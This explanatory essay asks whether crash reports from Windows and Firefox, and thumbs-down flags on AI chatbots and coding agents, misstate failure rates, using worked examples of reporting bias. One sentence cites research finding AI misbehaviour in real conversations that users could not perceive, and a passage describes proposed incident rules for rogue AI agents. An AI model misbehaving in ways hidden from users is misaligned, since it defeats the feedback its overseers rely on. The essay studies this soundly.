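# Crash reports as a model for AI incident reporting: does collecting only failures distort the failure rate?

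## What is a crash report, and what would its equivalent be for an AI system?

A crash report is a record that a computer sends to a software maker after a program stops working. Murphy (2004) of Microsoft Research recounts in *Automating Software Failure Reporting* that computer companies such as IBM, Tandem and Digital began servicing their customers' machines over telephone links in the 1970s and 1980s and later collected crash data automatically. The internet then made the method affordable for software producers of any size. Developers of AI chatbots and coding agents now have similar records in the conversations that users have marked as bad. Engineers can use these records to fix many problems, but whether they can also work out how often a system fails depends on what the records leave out.

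When the Firefox browser crashes, it can send its developer, Mozilla, a report with the browser version, the operating system, the time of the crash, the memory available, small fragments of the program's memory and a stack trace, which shows what code was running when it crashed. If the user agrees, the report also includes the address of the open web page. According to Mozilla's *Crash reports in Firefox for Desktop*, some reports also include a small crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory and state at the time of the crash. Automatic sending is off by default, so the report stays on the user's machine until the user submits it.

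Suppose someone asks the chatbot Claude to explain a clause in a lease, sees that the answer is wrong and presses the thumbs-down button. Claude's developer, Anthropic, then stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences that applied, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* An engineer who opens this record finds the question and the wrong answer, but Anthropic lists nothing in it that corresponds to a stack trace.

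Both are failure reports, meaning records that exist because something went wrong. The thumbs-down is a flag, a user's signal that an AI response was bad. Neither record includes any other use of the product. The Firefox report doesn't include sessions that ended normally or crashes that other users never reported. The lease conversation leaves out the conversations in which Claude read a lease correctly, and those in which it misread one and the user believed it.

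### Failures, exposure and reports

A failure is behaviour that departs from what the system should do, whether or not anyone notices. Formally, a product fails when it does not conform to its specification, but Murphy points out that users of commercial software don't usually read the specification, and that to them a product fails when it does not do what they expected. A crash is a failure by both definitions, but a chatbot's answer can be a failure by only one, since a user may dislike a correct answer or be content with a false one.

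A failure is also a single event, distinct from the fault that causes it. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, an account of Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting service, likewise distinguishes an "error", a single occasion when a program doesn't behave as its programmer intended, from a "bug", the root cause in the code, which can produce many errors.

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Engineers may count exposure in hours, runs, conversations or, for a car, miles. The rate means little without a stated unit, because a chatbot that makes one mistake in each fifty-reply conversation fails in 100% of its conversations and 2% of its replies.

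The reporting probability is the chance that a failure produces a report. When a browser crashes, the software detects the failure and the user only has to agree to send the record. To flag a bad answer from an AI system, users have to notice that it is bad, have a button within reach and take the trouble to press it. Sheahan (2026), at OpenAI, used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* describes some cases that appeared imperceptible to users. The reporting probability for such failures must be close to zero.

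A simple relation connects these quantities:

**reports per use = failure rate × reporting probability**

With *N* uses, *F* failures and *R* reports, the number of reports per use is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures reported, or R/N = (F/N) × (R/F). This holds exactly as long as every report concerns a real failure and no failure produces more than one report. A developer who has only the reports knows *R* and may know *N*, but has not observed *F*, which is needed to calculate both factors on the right-hand side.

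Suppose two chatbots each handle a million conversations, with these invented figures:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 4% |
| Reports | 200 | 400 |

Suppose chatbot B fails half as often as chatbot A but draws twice as many reports. B's users may be more expert, its report button may be easier to find, or its mistakes may be more obvious. Anyone who compared the two by number of reports would choose A, even though it fails more often.

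If all 400 reports are sound, B's failure rate is at least 400 in a million, or 0.04%. The reports do not usefully limit how high it could be. If users report 4% of failures, the failure rate is 1%, but if they report only 0.4%, it is 10%. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If a redesign doubles the chance that users press the button when something fails, reports double even if the failure rate stays the same.

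Mistaken flags also affect the number of reports. If *f* is the failure rate, *p* the probability that a failure is reported and *q* the probability that a user flags a conversation in which nothing went wrong, then the expected number of reports per use is *fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*. Even a small *q* can add many reports because most conversations go well. With *f* at 2%, *p* at 5% and *q* at 0.1%, almost half of all flags would be for conversations without a failure.

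Mozilla partly compensates for unreported crashes with "crash pings", which Firefox sends automatically unless the user has opted out of data collection. These are much smaller than full crash reports and contain only non-identifying metadata. Mozilla considers them a much more accurate representation of the browser's overall stability than full reports. They also cover crashes in background processes, for which Mozilla normally receives no report. But Firefox sends a ping only after a crash, so calculating a crash rate still requires data on hours of normal use from another source.

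### Three questions to ask of a pile of reports

People put three different questions to failure reports, and the evidence that settles one of them may be worthless for another.

A single good crash report can be enough to diagnose what went wrong. If the crash dump shows which function received a bad value, the engineer can correct the code without knowing how many people the crash affected.

Ranking problems by how common they are among the reports takes many records and some way of grouping them. Windows Error Reporting, for example, sorts incoming reports into "buckets" by probable cause so that programmers can start with the largest. The ranking describes the reports, but it is easily mistaken for a description of the product. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) classified issues that users had filed about AI coding agents. Crashes made up 23 of the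 90 issues (26%) for Google's Gemini CLI but only 2% of those for OpenAI's Codex. This does not mean that Gemini CLI crashes thirteen times as often, because Codex might crash just as much and draw far more complaints about other things.

To estimate how often the system fails, the developer needs to know its exposure, meaning how much it was used, and roughly how many failures nobody reported. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) says that public databases of AI incidents over-represent highly visible events. It recommends estimating the probability of failure from other data, such as tests with known error rates, or monitoring in live use that also logs failures caught before they took effect.

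Selection bias makes the third question, and often the second, hard to answer. This is the error that arises when the cases collected differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. Suppose a chatbot invents a fact in 9,000 conversations and needlessly refuses a request in 1,000. Users seldom notice the inventions and report 1% of them, or 90. They always notice refusals and report 30% of them, or 300. Refusals are then a tenth of the failures but more than three quarters of the reports. Collecting more reports in the same way would give a more precise figure with the same distortion.

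Ratings can have the same bias even when they include praise. Customers rated only 5.55% of the support conversations in *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), and those who left a rating differed from those who did not.

### What AI developers collect

Rating buttons are the most familiar AI counterpart of the crash report. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's version in May 2023, which had thumbs up and down, a text box for comments, checkboxes for the kind of fault, and a question about whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the original. Claude and Google's Gemini had similar features. Cooper and Zafiroglu draw on a survey of 526 people to argue that ChatGPT's design encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. Their concern is public participation in AI development. But if an interface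 encourages some complaints and discourages others, the probability that a failure is reported will also depend on its type, which is why the refusals dominated the example above.

Rating a chatbot's response usually sends the company much more than the rating. When a ChatGPT user rates a response, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Users can report more serious problems through the same thumbs-down button, under "Safety or Legal concern", or through a separate web form. Gemini users can pick a reason for a bad rating or use "Report a problem", with an optional screenshot. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, trained staff review the feedback and the attached conversation, and the company keeps reviewed material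 for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

The records differ in ways that affect diagnosis. When a user submits feedback, Google also collects personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the conversation. That protects privacy, but if Claude misread a file in the user's Drive, the engineer may receive the wrong answer without the file. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's identity before it uses the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with that person's other conversations. An analyst who has only the flagged conversation therefore can't tell whether it was the user's only bad one in a hundred or the latest of many.

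Users cannot flag some failures because they have no feedback button. Gemini accepts feedback only from people who have signed in. OpenAI disables feedback by default for every organisation in the Playground, a page where developers try out its models, and the thumbs-down button appears only after an account owner turns it on. Until then, the probability that a failure is reported through that channel is zero, however badly the model performs.

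Coding agents come closest to the older software practice of crash reporting, partly because they are ordinary programs wrapped around a model. Anthropic's *Data usage*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes several separate channels. Operational errors go automatically to Sentry, an error-logging service. This is on by default for people who connect directly to Anthropic and off for those who reach Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock. If the model writes bad code, the user has to report it by typing `/feedback`, which sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. Claude Code can therefore report faults in the program automatically, but it relies on users to report faults in the model's work. OpenAI's Codex also has a `/feedback` command, which, according to *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, prompts the user to include logs or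 diagnostics for the maintainers.

Claude Code also displays a short survey about how the session is going. The answer records only a rating, and Claude Code may then ask separately for permission to upload the transcript. The survey can appear whether or not anything has gone wrong, and users can set the probability that it appears, so it is closer to sampling than to crash reporting, although people can ignore it.

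AI developers have one advantage over makers of desktop software. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, every prompt and reply passes through them, so the developer can measure total use by counting conversations, without asking users for data. But unflagged conversations have no label to show whether they went well.

A fuller equivalent of the crash dump exists mostly as a proposal. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator would need after an AI agent causes harm: the prompts, any web pages or other material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, the exact version of the system, the state of its tools before and after, and settings such as the random seed, which help to re-create the event. They take their method chiefly from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They mention ordinary software briefly,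 suggesting that developers ask users for diagnostic details, "as is standard with many software packages". A group of technology companies has since drafted similar rules. Under these rules, described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, tool calls and permissions after an incident and send a first confidential report to a body called SAFE within four business days. They would also report certain near misses, so the reports would include some events that did no damage, but only those that somebody noticed.

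## What can engineers learn from crash reports alone?

Microsoft and more than 700 other companies have found thousands of bugs through Windows Error Reporting, a service that collects almost nothing from programs that are working normally. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, a paper by the engineers who built the service, describes ten years of its use. By the end of that period, about a billion computers could send it reports. The results are strong evidence that failure reports are enough to find and fix many bugs.

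### How a crash becomes a report

Windows creates a report after a crash, and also when a program has not responded to the user for five seconds, when an installation fails, or when a check that programmers wrote into the code finds a condition that should never occur. Windows sends nothing until the user or a network administrator has agreed.

The computer then works out a label for the report's bucket, usually by combining the program's name and version, the component that failed and the exact position in that component's code. If two people's copies of Word fail at the same instruction, both computers produce the same label, so the server can count the crashes together without receiving any memory contents from either computer.

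The computer first sends the label, and the server's reply indicates whether engineers want more data. Over 90% of reports end there, and the server adds one crash to the count for a known bucket. For the rest, the computer looks up which data the engineers want, uploads it and then checks for a known fix. The upload is usually a small crash dump, or "minidump", which contains the chain of function calls in progress, a list of loaded components and selected areas of memory.

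By default, the service tries to collect only three dumps per bucket every 30 days. An engineer who needs more can request full memory dumps, log files or program settings from the next computers that report the same problem. One team collected 100,000 dumps from a single bucket to track down a set of hangs.

An analysis program on the server looks for the function most likely to be at fault by giving each function in the chain of calls a priority from 0 to 5. A standard routine for copying memory gets 0, because when it crashes, another function has usually given it a bad address. The program therefore looks further back along the chain.

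The sorting often goes wrong. In a preview of Office 2010, as many as 37% of PowerPoint reports may have been put in the wrong bucket, mostly because reports of a single bug were split across several. A common bug spread over five buckets can then rank below a rarer one that fills a single bucket. Engineers tend to catch and correct the opposite mistake, two bugs in one bucket, because reports of the second bug keep arriving after they fix the first.

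### Deciding which bugs to fix first

An early motto of the Windows Error Reporting team was "data not decibels", meaning that bugs affecting the most users should take priority over those that the loudest customers complain about. In Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get before Windows…* (2010), Windows developer Raymond Chen compares each report to a vote and says that in practice 1% of the bugs cause half of the crashes. The pattern was similar in the Office 2010 preview, where the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all error reports, according to the 2011 version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. Three weeks into the preview, which 9,000 employees had installed, programmers had fixed bugs responsible for over 22% of the reports.

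When reports are this concentrated, ranking bugs by number of reports can be useful even if the ranking is inaccurate. Suppose one bug has 100,000 reports and another has 50. For the two to be equally common, users would have to be 2,000 times as likely to report the first bug as the second. But if the counts are 1,000 and 800, a modest difference in how likely users are to report each bug could reverse the order.

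A large number of reports can also come from only a few people. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop, and a single computer sent 27,000 reports.

In data from Windows, Internet Explorer and several other products, Microsoft's engineers found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported through Windows Error Reporting as one reported directly by a person. Their explanation is that automatic reports record the program's internal state, while people describe what they saw on the screen. *Scalable Statistical Root Cause Analysis on App Telemetry* (2020) gives the example of a user who writes "photo upload failed", which helps engineers group similar complaints but is unlikely to point to the cause.

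The quality of the record may not explain the whole difference. Windows Error Reporting receives only the failures that software can detect, which may be easier to fix. Programmers also have more reason to work on a bug with thousands of automatic reports than on one with a single complaint.

Automatic reports also reveal bugs that other methods miss. Before the release of Windows Vista, programmers fixed over 100,000 bugs found with tools that analyse code without running it. Reports from test versions then led them to another 5,000.

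### Comparing reports with reports

Comparing crash reports can reveal causes that no single crash dump shows. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events. That code had a good reputation, so the engineers looked for something else the crashing computers had in common. They found that 96% of them were running the same third-party device driver, a program that lets Windows control a piece of hardware.

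That figure would mean little if nearly every Windows computer had the driver. Microsoft's engineers checked this without surveying normal computers, by looking at reports of all other errors, which also list the drivers on each machine. The driver appeared in well below 96% of those reports. The engineers approached the company, which found a bug in its driver that was corrupting memory.

The comparison works without exposure data because the unknown quantities cancel. Suppose *n* computers have the driver. On average, each has *a* crashes of the kind under investigation and *b* other errors, and users report the same share *r* of both. Microsoft then receives *nar* reports of the crash and *nbr* reports of other errors. Their ratio is *a*/*b*, which doesn't depend on the number of computers or the share of errors reported. Engineers can calculate the same ratio for computers without the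 driver and compare the two.

With invented numbers, the reports might look like this:

| | Reports of this crash | Reports of other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with the driver | 960 | 3,000 |
| Computers without the driver | 40 | 7,000 |

Computers with the driver send 0.32 reports of this crash for every report of another error, compared with about 0.0057 for computers without it. The first ratio is 56 times the second, which is good reason to suspect the driver, even though nobody knows how many computers have it or how many crashes went unreported.

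This reasoning assumes that the driver has no effect on other errors. If it also caused many other crashes, it would appear in more of the comparison reports, and the ratio would come out too low. The reasoning also assumes that users with the driver aren't especially likely to report this crash, though they may report more or fewer of their errors overall than other users do.

Both sets of reports must also come from similar groups of users. When Microsoft tested Windows XP Service Pack 2, nearly 5% of the crash reports came from computers whose owners had set the processor to run faster than its rated speed. After the general release, the figure fell to around 1%. An engineer who compared a crash from the test version with other errors from the general release could wrongly blame the processor speed.

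Even a sound comparison of this kind only identifies a suspected cause. The driver might have come with a particular laptop whose faulty memory was causing the crashes. Microsoft could be confident that the driver was the cause because its maker then found the bug. The comparison also doesn't give a failure rate, since the ratio could be 56 whether the crash happens every day or every ten years.

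Engineers can also do without exposure data by comparing reports over time. In 2007 Microsoft received crash reports that pointed to a fault in a particular processor. The manufacturer already knew of the fault but did not know it could occur so often. Two days after the manufacturer released a fix, reports had fallen to 20% of their peak. The number of computers in use and people's willingness to report crashes are unlikely to change much in two days, so the fix is the obvious explanation.

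The assumptions become harder to defend over longer periods. To see whether drivers had improved between 2004 and 2006, Microsoft's engineers divided the number of crashes from each type of driver by the number from hardware failures. This ratio fell every year for all types except anti-virus and storage drivers. The drop shows an improvement only if hardware failures stayed about as common, which the engineers acknowledged they could not prove from their reports.

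### Crashes that are not software bugs

Crash reports can also show that there is no bug to fix. Some Firefox crashes may come from a "bit-flip", in which a 0 in the computer's memory turns into a 1 or the reverse. Gabriele Svelto of Mozilla reported in March 2026 that an automatic check had found signs of a possible bit-flip in about 25,000 of the roughly 470,000 crash reports Mozilla received in a week, or about 5%.

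The check works out which memory address the program was using when it crashed and tests that address for a flipped bit. Svelto considers it conservative and thinks the true share could be up to 10%. He also cites a memory test that Firefox can run after a crash. Among users who ran it, the test found one real hardware fault for every two crashes that Mozilla had attributed to bit-flips, although it examines at most one gigabyte of memory for up to three seconds.

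This information is valuable to Firefox's programmers. Those who worked on the part of the browser that frees unused memory had been trying to diagnose crashes that seemed impossible, and bad memory turned out to be the cause. Svelto adds that hardware faults were obscuring the reports of real but uncommon bugs. Hardware faults may also explain some of the buckets that contain only one report. Microsoft's engineers had treated these as sorting mistakes because, in their experience, a real bug always occurs more than once.

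The 5% is a share of reported crashes, not the rate at which Firefox crashes or the share of computers with bad memory. Svelto points out that Firefox crashes more often for users with faulty hardware. Suppose 100 computers each crash once a month because of bugs in Firefox, and one of them also has bad memory that causes five more crashes. Bad memory then accounts for 5 of the 105 crashes, or about 5%, but only 1% of the computers have it. Mozilla can't easily check how far this applies to its own figures, because it designed its crash reports so that nobody could trace them to individual users.

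### Why successful runs help with diagnosis

*Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) argues that crash reports are incomplete even for finding bugs. Because they record nothing about successful runs, engineers cannot easily tell behaviour that causes a crash from behaviour common to all runs. The paper proposes collecting a small amount of information from every run, whether or not it crashed.

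They tested the idea on ccrypt, an encryption program with a known bug. It crashed if it asked whether to overwrite an existing file and the user ended the input without answering. The researchers tracked 1,710 predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given point in the program, such as "this function returned zero". Of 2,990 test runs, 88 crashed.

Using the crashes alone, the researchers could rule out every predicate that was never true in a crashing run, which left 45 candidates. Only two remained after they also ruled out those that had been true in a successful run. One was that the function that reads the user's answer had returned nothing, which directly caused the crash. The other was that the output file already existed, and the program asks its question only if it does.

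Few bugs are so clear-cut. Many make a crash more likely without making it certain, and most large programs have several bugs at once. In Liblit, Naik and colleagues' *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), the researchers therefore scored each predicate by how much it raised the probability of failure. They started with the share of runs that failed among those in which predicate *P* was true:

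**Failure(P) = F(P) / (S(P) + F(P))**

Here *F(P)* is the number of failing runs in which the program recorded *P* as true, and *S(P)* is the number of successful ones. A high score may still be misleading, as this fragment of code shows:

```
f = ...;
if (f == NULL) {
    x = 0;
    *f;
}
```

The variable *f* should hold the address of something in memory. If *f* is empty ("null"), the program sets *x* to zero and then crashes when it tries to use the address. Every run in which *x* is zero at that point will crash, so the predicate "*x* is zero" has a Failure score of 1. But setting *x* to zero doesn't cause the crash, because the program is already bound to crash when it reaches that line.

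To deal with this, the researchers calculated a second score, the share of runs that failed among all those in which the program checked *P*, whether *P* was true or false:

**Context(P) = F(P observed) / (S(P observed) + F(P observed))**

The difference between the two is the score that matters:

**Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)**

Suppose 1,000 runs reach the test of *f*, that *f* is null in 50 of them, and that the program has no other bugs. The scores are then:

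| Predicate | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* is null | 50/50 = 1 | 50/1,000 = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| *x* is zero | 50/50 = 1 | 50/50 = 1 | 0 |

The method correctly picks out the null address and discards *x*. In one case study, of the music player Rhythmbox, it reduced 857,384 predicates to 537, and removing duplicates then left 15.

An engineer with only crash reports could not calculate a useful score. With no successful runs, *S* is zero for every predicate, so Failure and Context both equal 1. Increase is then zero for every predicate, including the real cause.

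Microsoft's driver comparison avoids this problem by using reports of other errors in place of successful runs, but it can't identify factors that make all kinds of failure more likely. For example, Liblit and colleagues noticed that many programs are more likely to crash when the user starts them with a long list of options, because unusual combinations of options lead to rarely used code. Long lists would be common in reports of every kind of crash, so comparing one kind with another would show little difference. Such general predictors were useless to the researchers for isolating individual bugs, but would matter to someone who wanted to know when a program is unreliable.

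### The cost of recording every run

Recording every predicate in every run would make programs too slow, so the researchers used random sampling. Each time a program reaches a predicate check, it has a 1 in 100 chance of recording the result. Recording every hundredth check would be simpler but could produce a biased sample. If a loop contained two checks, the program would record one of them on every fiftieth pass and never record the other. To save time, the program draws a random number in advance that sets how many checks to skip before the next recording, instead of making a random choice at each check.

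Sampling misses most events in any one run, but a large number of users makes up for this. Suppose an event happens in one run in a hundred and the program records only one check in a thousand. Liblit and colleagues calculated that 230,258 runs would give a 90% chance of recording the event at least once. Office XP sold sixty million licences in its first year. If each licence meant two uses of Word a week, collecting that many runs would take nineteen minutes.

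Microsoft's engineers were not convinced that continuous recording was worthwhile. In a 30-day study of MSN Explorer, a web browser, they found that less than 1% of users had any error, and fewer than a quarter of those had a second. Nearly all the data would therefore come from users who had no errors, and the total overhead for each bug found would be high. Windows Error Reporting can instead turn on extra recording the next time a program runs after a failure. Sampling one check in a thousand slowed ccrypt by less than 4%, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a small slowdown for every user is justified.

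In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, stack traces were useful in about half the cases and contained essentially no information about the cause in the other half. In an image-processing program called EXIF, one stack trace ended in a routine that copies memory, but the mistake was in a different function that had stopped early and left some data unset. That function was no longer running when the program crashed, so it didn't appear in the trace. With the predicate scores, the researchers needed less than twenty minutes to find and verify the cause of each of the three bugs they found in EXIF.

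This result comes from five programs run on random inputs, so the proportion may differ for commercial software. Microsoft also collects more than stack traces, and its engineers can ask for a full memory dump if the first report isn't enough. But a dump shows the program's state after the failure, when evidence of an earlier mistake may already be gone.

### What would count as a successful run of an AI system?

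With most software, engineers can treat any run that ends without a crash as successful, but this doesn't work for bugs that only produce wrong output. Liblit and colleagues included such a bug in a test on MOSS, a program that detects plagiarism. To find out which runs had failed, they had to compare the faulty version's output with that of a correct version. Once they had labeled the runs, their method worked the same way as it did for crashes.

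The AI equivalent of a successful run is therefore a complete record of a task that someone has checked and found correct. For a coding agent, it could be a session whose code passes a reliable set of tests. For a chatbot that explains a lease, it would be a conversation whose explanation someone with the right knowledge has confirmed.

Conversations that nobody flagged are a poor substitute for conversations known to have succeeded. Suppose a chatbot misreads 60 out of 100 scanned leases and 20 out of 100 leases that users pasted in as text. The failure rate is 60% for scans and 40% overall, so the Increase score for scans, which is the difference between the two, is 20 percentage points. If users flag 5% of the failures in both groups and the developer counts every other conversation as a success, the rates fall to 3% and 2%, and the score falls to one point. Scans still appear to be a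 problem, but the developer would need many more conversations to be sure.

The result can be worse if people notice mistakes more easily when they have pasted in the text themselves. If users flagged 20% of failures on pasted leases and still flagged 5% of those on scans, the developer would see four flags for pasted leases and three for scans. The score for scans would be slightly negative, and the developer would look for the problem in the wrong place.

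Developers can sometimes get successful runs from AI agents by rerunning a task that failed. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly reran tasks that a team of AI agents had failed. In one example, the agents had to find a figure in a University of Leicester paper about how many fish a dragon would need to eat. The failed runs often included the same badly worded web search, while the successful ones typically used a better search. The method identified the action responsible for the failure in only 29% of the 184 failed runs in a benchmark, though this was better than the 12 methods the researchers compared it with.

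Another approach is to learn what successful runs usually look like. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 successful runs and used it to find the steps in failed runs that departed most from the usual pattern. It did better than asking large language models, including GPT-5, to find the mistakes. They note that software can decide whether a run succeeded if the task has a checkable answer, but people may have to judge subjective tasks.

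More recent evidence suggests that successful runs are not always necessary. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built from failed runs alone. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so together they show what normal behaviour looks like, much as Microsoft could tell from reports of other errors how common the driver was. An early mistake can make later steps look worse than the mistake itself, so when a suspicious step relied heavily on an earlier one, the method shifts some of the suspicion to that earlier step.

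On one set of test runs, this method found the step that caused the failure in 48% of cases, compared with 17% for the method that Yeh and colleagues trained on successes. It also did better on the other four sets when both methods used the same underlying model. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because the test required a single decisive step and Yeh and colleagues designed their method to find every step that contributed to a failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also adjusted their method's settings using some runs in which people had already marked the mistake. Like Microsoft's engineers, they began with runs they already knew had failed.

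## Why do crash reports misstate how often software fails?

To turn crash reports into a failure rate, a software maker has to know what share of crashes users report. Engineers at Microsoft and Mozilla measured that share and found that it varied widely between versions of the same product and between kinds of crash. On Windows, it rose while the software was improving. Both companies found other ways to count failures, but those methods also have gaps.

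### More reports from fewer errors

From January 2003 to January 2009, the number of reports Microsoft received through Windows Error Reporting grew 30-fold, while the number of computers connecting to Windows Update grew only 13-fold. Reports per computer therefore rose about 2.3-fold, which looks like a serious decline in quality. Yet *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, a paper by the engineers who ran the service, states that errors per user fell as people adopted Windows XP Service Pack 2 from August 2004, and kept falling as they adopted Windows Vista from October 2006.

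Vista let users agree once to send all future reports, which almost doubled the rate at which people opted in. Using software that monitored more than 100,000 customers' computers, Microsoft estimated that users submitted 40% to 50% of error reports on XP and 70% to 80% on Vista.

That difference alone would multiply the number of reports by between 1.4 (70% divided by 50%) and 2 (80% divided by 40%). Vista users could have had 29% to 50% fewer errors than XP users and still sent Microsoft the same number of reports.

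Vista also reported events that earlier versions did not, such as background services that stopped responding, failed installations, and programs that held on to memory they no longer needed. These problems may have been just as common on XP, but Microsoft received no reports of them.

The engineers don't say how much each change contributed. If every computer had switched to Vista by 2009, the higher submission rate would explain a factor of 1.4 to 2 out of the 2.3, and the new kinds of error would have to explain the rest. Many computers still ran XP, so the submission rate probably explains less than that. The engineers also don't say how much errors per user fell.

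Microsoft could use a measured submission rate to correct the counts. If a group of XP users sent 450 reports, a submission rate of 40% to 50% would imply 900 to 1,125 errors. If a Vista group of the same size sent 750, a rate of 70% to 80% would imply about 940 to 1,070. The apparent two-thirds rise disappears, but the ranges are too wide to reveal a small improvement. The correction also assumes that people with monitored computers were as willing to send reports as everyone else.

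### Two dashboards with opposite rankings

In 2016 Mozilla had two dashboards that showed conflicting crash rates for Firefox. The older one, arewestableyet.com, showed a higher rate for Release, the version most people use, than for Beta, a test version that comes out earlier. The newer one showed a higher rate for Beta.

The older dashboard showed how many crash reports users submitted per 100 installations active that day. The newer one showed crashes per 1,000 hours that people had Firefox open, based on telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends automatically unless the user turns it off. The dashboards therefore counted different sets of crashes and divided them by different measures of use.

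Mozilla's *Investigate why Beta's crash rates are better than Release according to arewestableyet.com*, an entry in its bug tracker, lists several possible explanations. Release users might submit a larger share of their crashes, or they might keep the browser open for longer each day. Either would be enough to reverse the ranking, as these invented figures show:

| | Different reporting: Release | Different reporting: Beta | Different use: Release | Different use: Beta |
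|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active installations | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of use | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| Crashes | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Share reported | 40% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Reports per 100 installations | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Crashes per 1,000 hours | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The older dashboard is wrong about which version crashes more if only reporting differs, but both dashboards are right if only use differs. In that case, Release users have more crashes per day because they browse for twice as long, but Beta is more likely to crash in any given hour.

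The older dashboard also left out the earliest test builds of each Beta, though builds before the sixth accounted for only about 8% of that week's Beta crash reports. Release and Beta may also have been so close that small statistical quirks could put either one ahead.

Mozilla closed the entry after an engineer found that Release users submitted a larger share of their crashes than Beta users, which made Release look worse on the older dashboard. In earlier notes on crash data, Mozilla had guessed the opposite, that beta testers might be more willing to send reports. Using that guess to correct the figures would have made the error larger.

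The 2016 explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The engineer called the study "partially-scientific". Its code, published in *Subprocess Crash Submission Rates* (chutten, 2016), used 40% of one day's telemetry and covered only crashes of web pages and plugins, while the older dashboard's rate also included crashes of the whole browser. The engineer also did not check whether Release users kept Firefox open longer, so differences in use may explain part of the reversal.

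### Crashes that users don't notice

Whether Firefox users report a crash depends heavily on which part of the program fails. The manager of a Firefox team gave approximate submission rates in a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. If the whole browser closes, a window asks the user to send a report, and about 70% agree. If only a tab crashes, the request appears inside the tab, and about 30% agree. The speaker presumed that the others close the tab and carry on.

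Mozilla receives reports for about 0.1% of crashes in background processes. Firefox runs tasks such as decoding video in separate processes and restarts them when they fail, so the user may see only a brief glitch. Firefox doesn't ask the user to send a report, because a pop-up might be more annoying than the crash. The few reports that Mozilla receives come from people who have turned on automatic sending. At these rates, a thousand crashes of each kind would produce 700 reports, 300 reports and one report.

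Users may also stop reporting a crash that keeps happening. In Mozilla's *Crash report submission*, an engineer says there is some evidence that people are more likely to submit new crashes than ones they have already reported. If so, voluntary reports miss a larger share of crashes among the users who have the most of them.

These differences matter when a redesign turns one kind of crash into another. Firefox once ran web pages in the same process as the rest of the browser, so a faulty page could bring everything down. Mozilla then moved pages into separate "content processes". In Mozilla's *Compare crash submission rates for e10s vs. non-e10s*, engineers compared the two designs using data from an experiment on a 2016 Beta:

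| Crashes per 1,000 hours of use | Old design | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole browser | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Web pages | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Total | 15.7 | 23.0 |

The redesign nearly halved the number of crashes that closed the whole browser, but total crashes rose by 47%. Mozilla's monitoring at the time suggested that users reported 50% to 60% of whole-browser crashes and about 10% of web page crashes. At rates of 55% and 10%, users would submit about 7.6 reports per 1,000 hours with the old design and about 5.5 with the new one. Voluntary reports would therefore fall by 28% despite the rise in crashes.

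The submission rates are uncertain. When the engineers calculated them from telemetry for this experiment, they found that users had tried to submit only 17% to 19% of whole-browser crashes, and they could not explain why so few. With those rates, reports would rise by about 22%, still less than half the true increase. Neither calculation accounts for severity, and many users would accept a few more broken tabs in return for fewer crashes that close the whole browser.

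### Counting crashes without asking users

Mozilla addressed this problem by using data collected automatically. Its Mission Control dashboard, announced in *Mission Control 1.0* (2018), used all the crashes recorded by telemetry instead of "the arbitrary sample that users decide to submit". It divided the number of crashes by hours of use and reported each operating system separately, so that the large number of Windows users would not hide a problem on Macs. *Firefox Crash Graphs*, another Mozilla report, used the crashes that telemetry recorded for a representative 1% sample of Release users.

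Crash rates per hour can be misleading just after an update. *Better or worse* (2017) reports that three Firefox versions in a row appeared to crash far more than their predecessors when they first came out. One likely reason is that Firefox installs an update when it restarts, and a crash forces a restart. People whose browsers crash often therefore tend to get new versions sooner, and their crashes raise the new version's crash rate even if their computers are the cause.

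The timing of the data can also make a new version's crash rate look too high at first. Firefox reports its hours of use when the user closes it, when it restarts after a crash, or after about a day. Suppose a thousand people start using a new version at nine o'clock and ten of them crash within the hour, after half an hour on average. If everyone else is still browsing at ten o'clock, Mozilla has data on ten crashes and five hours of use, which gives a rate of 2,000 crashes per 1,000 hours, when the true rate is about 10.

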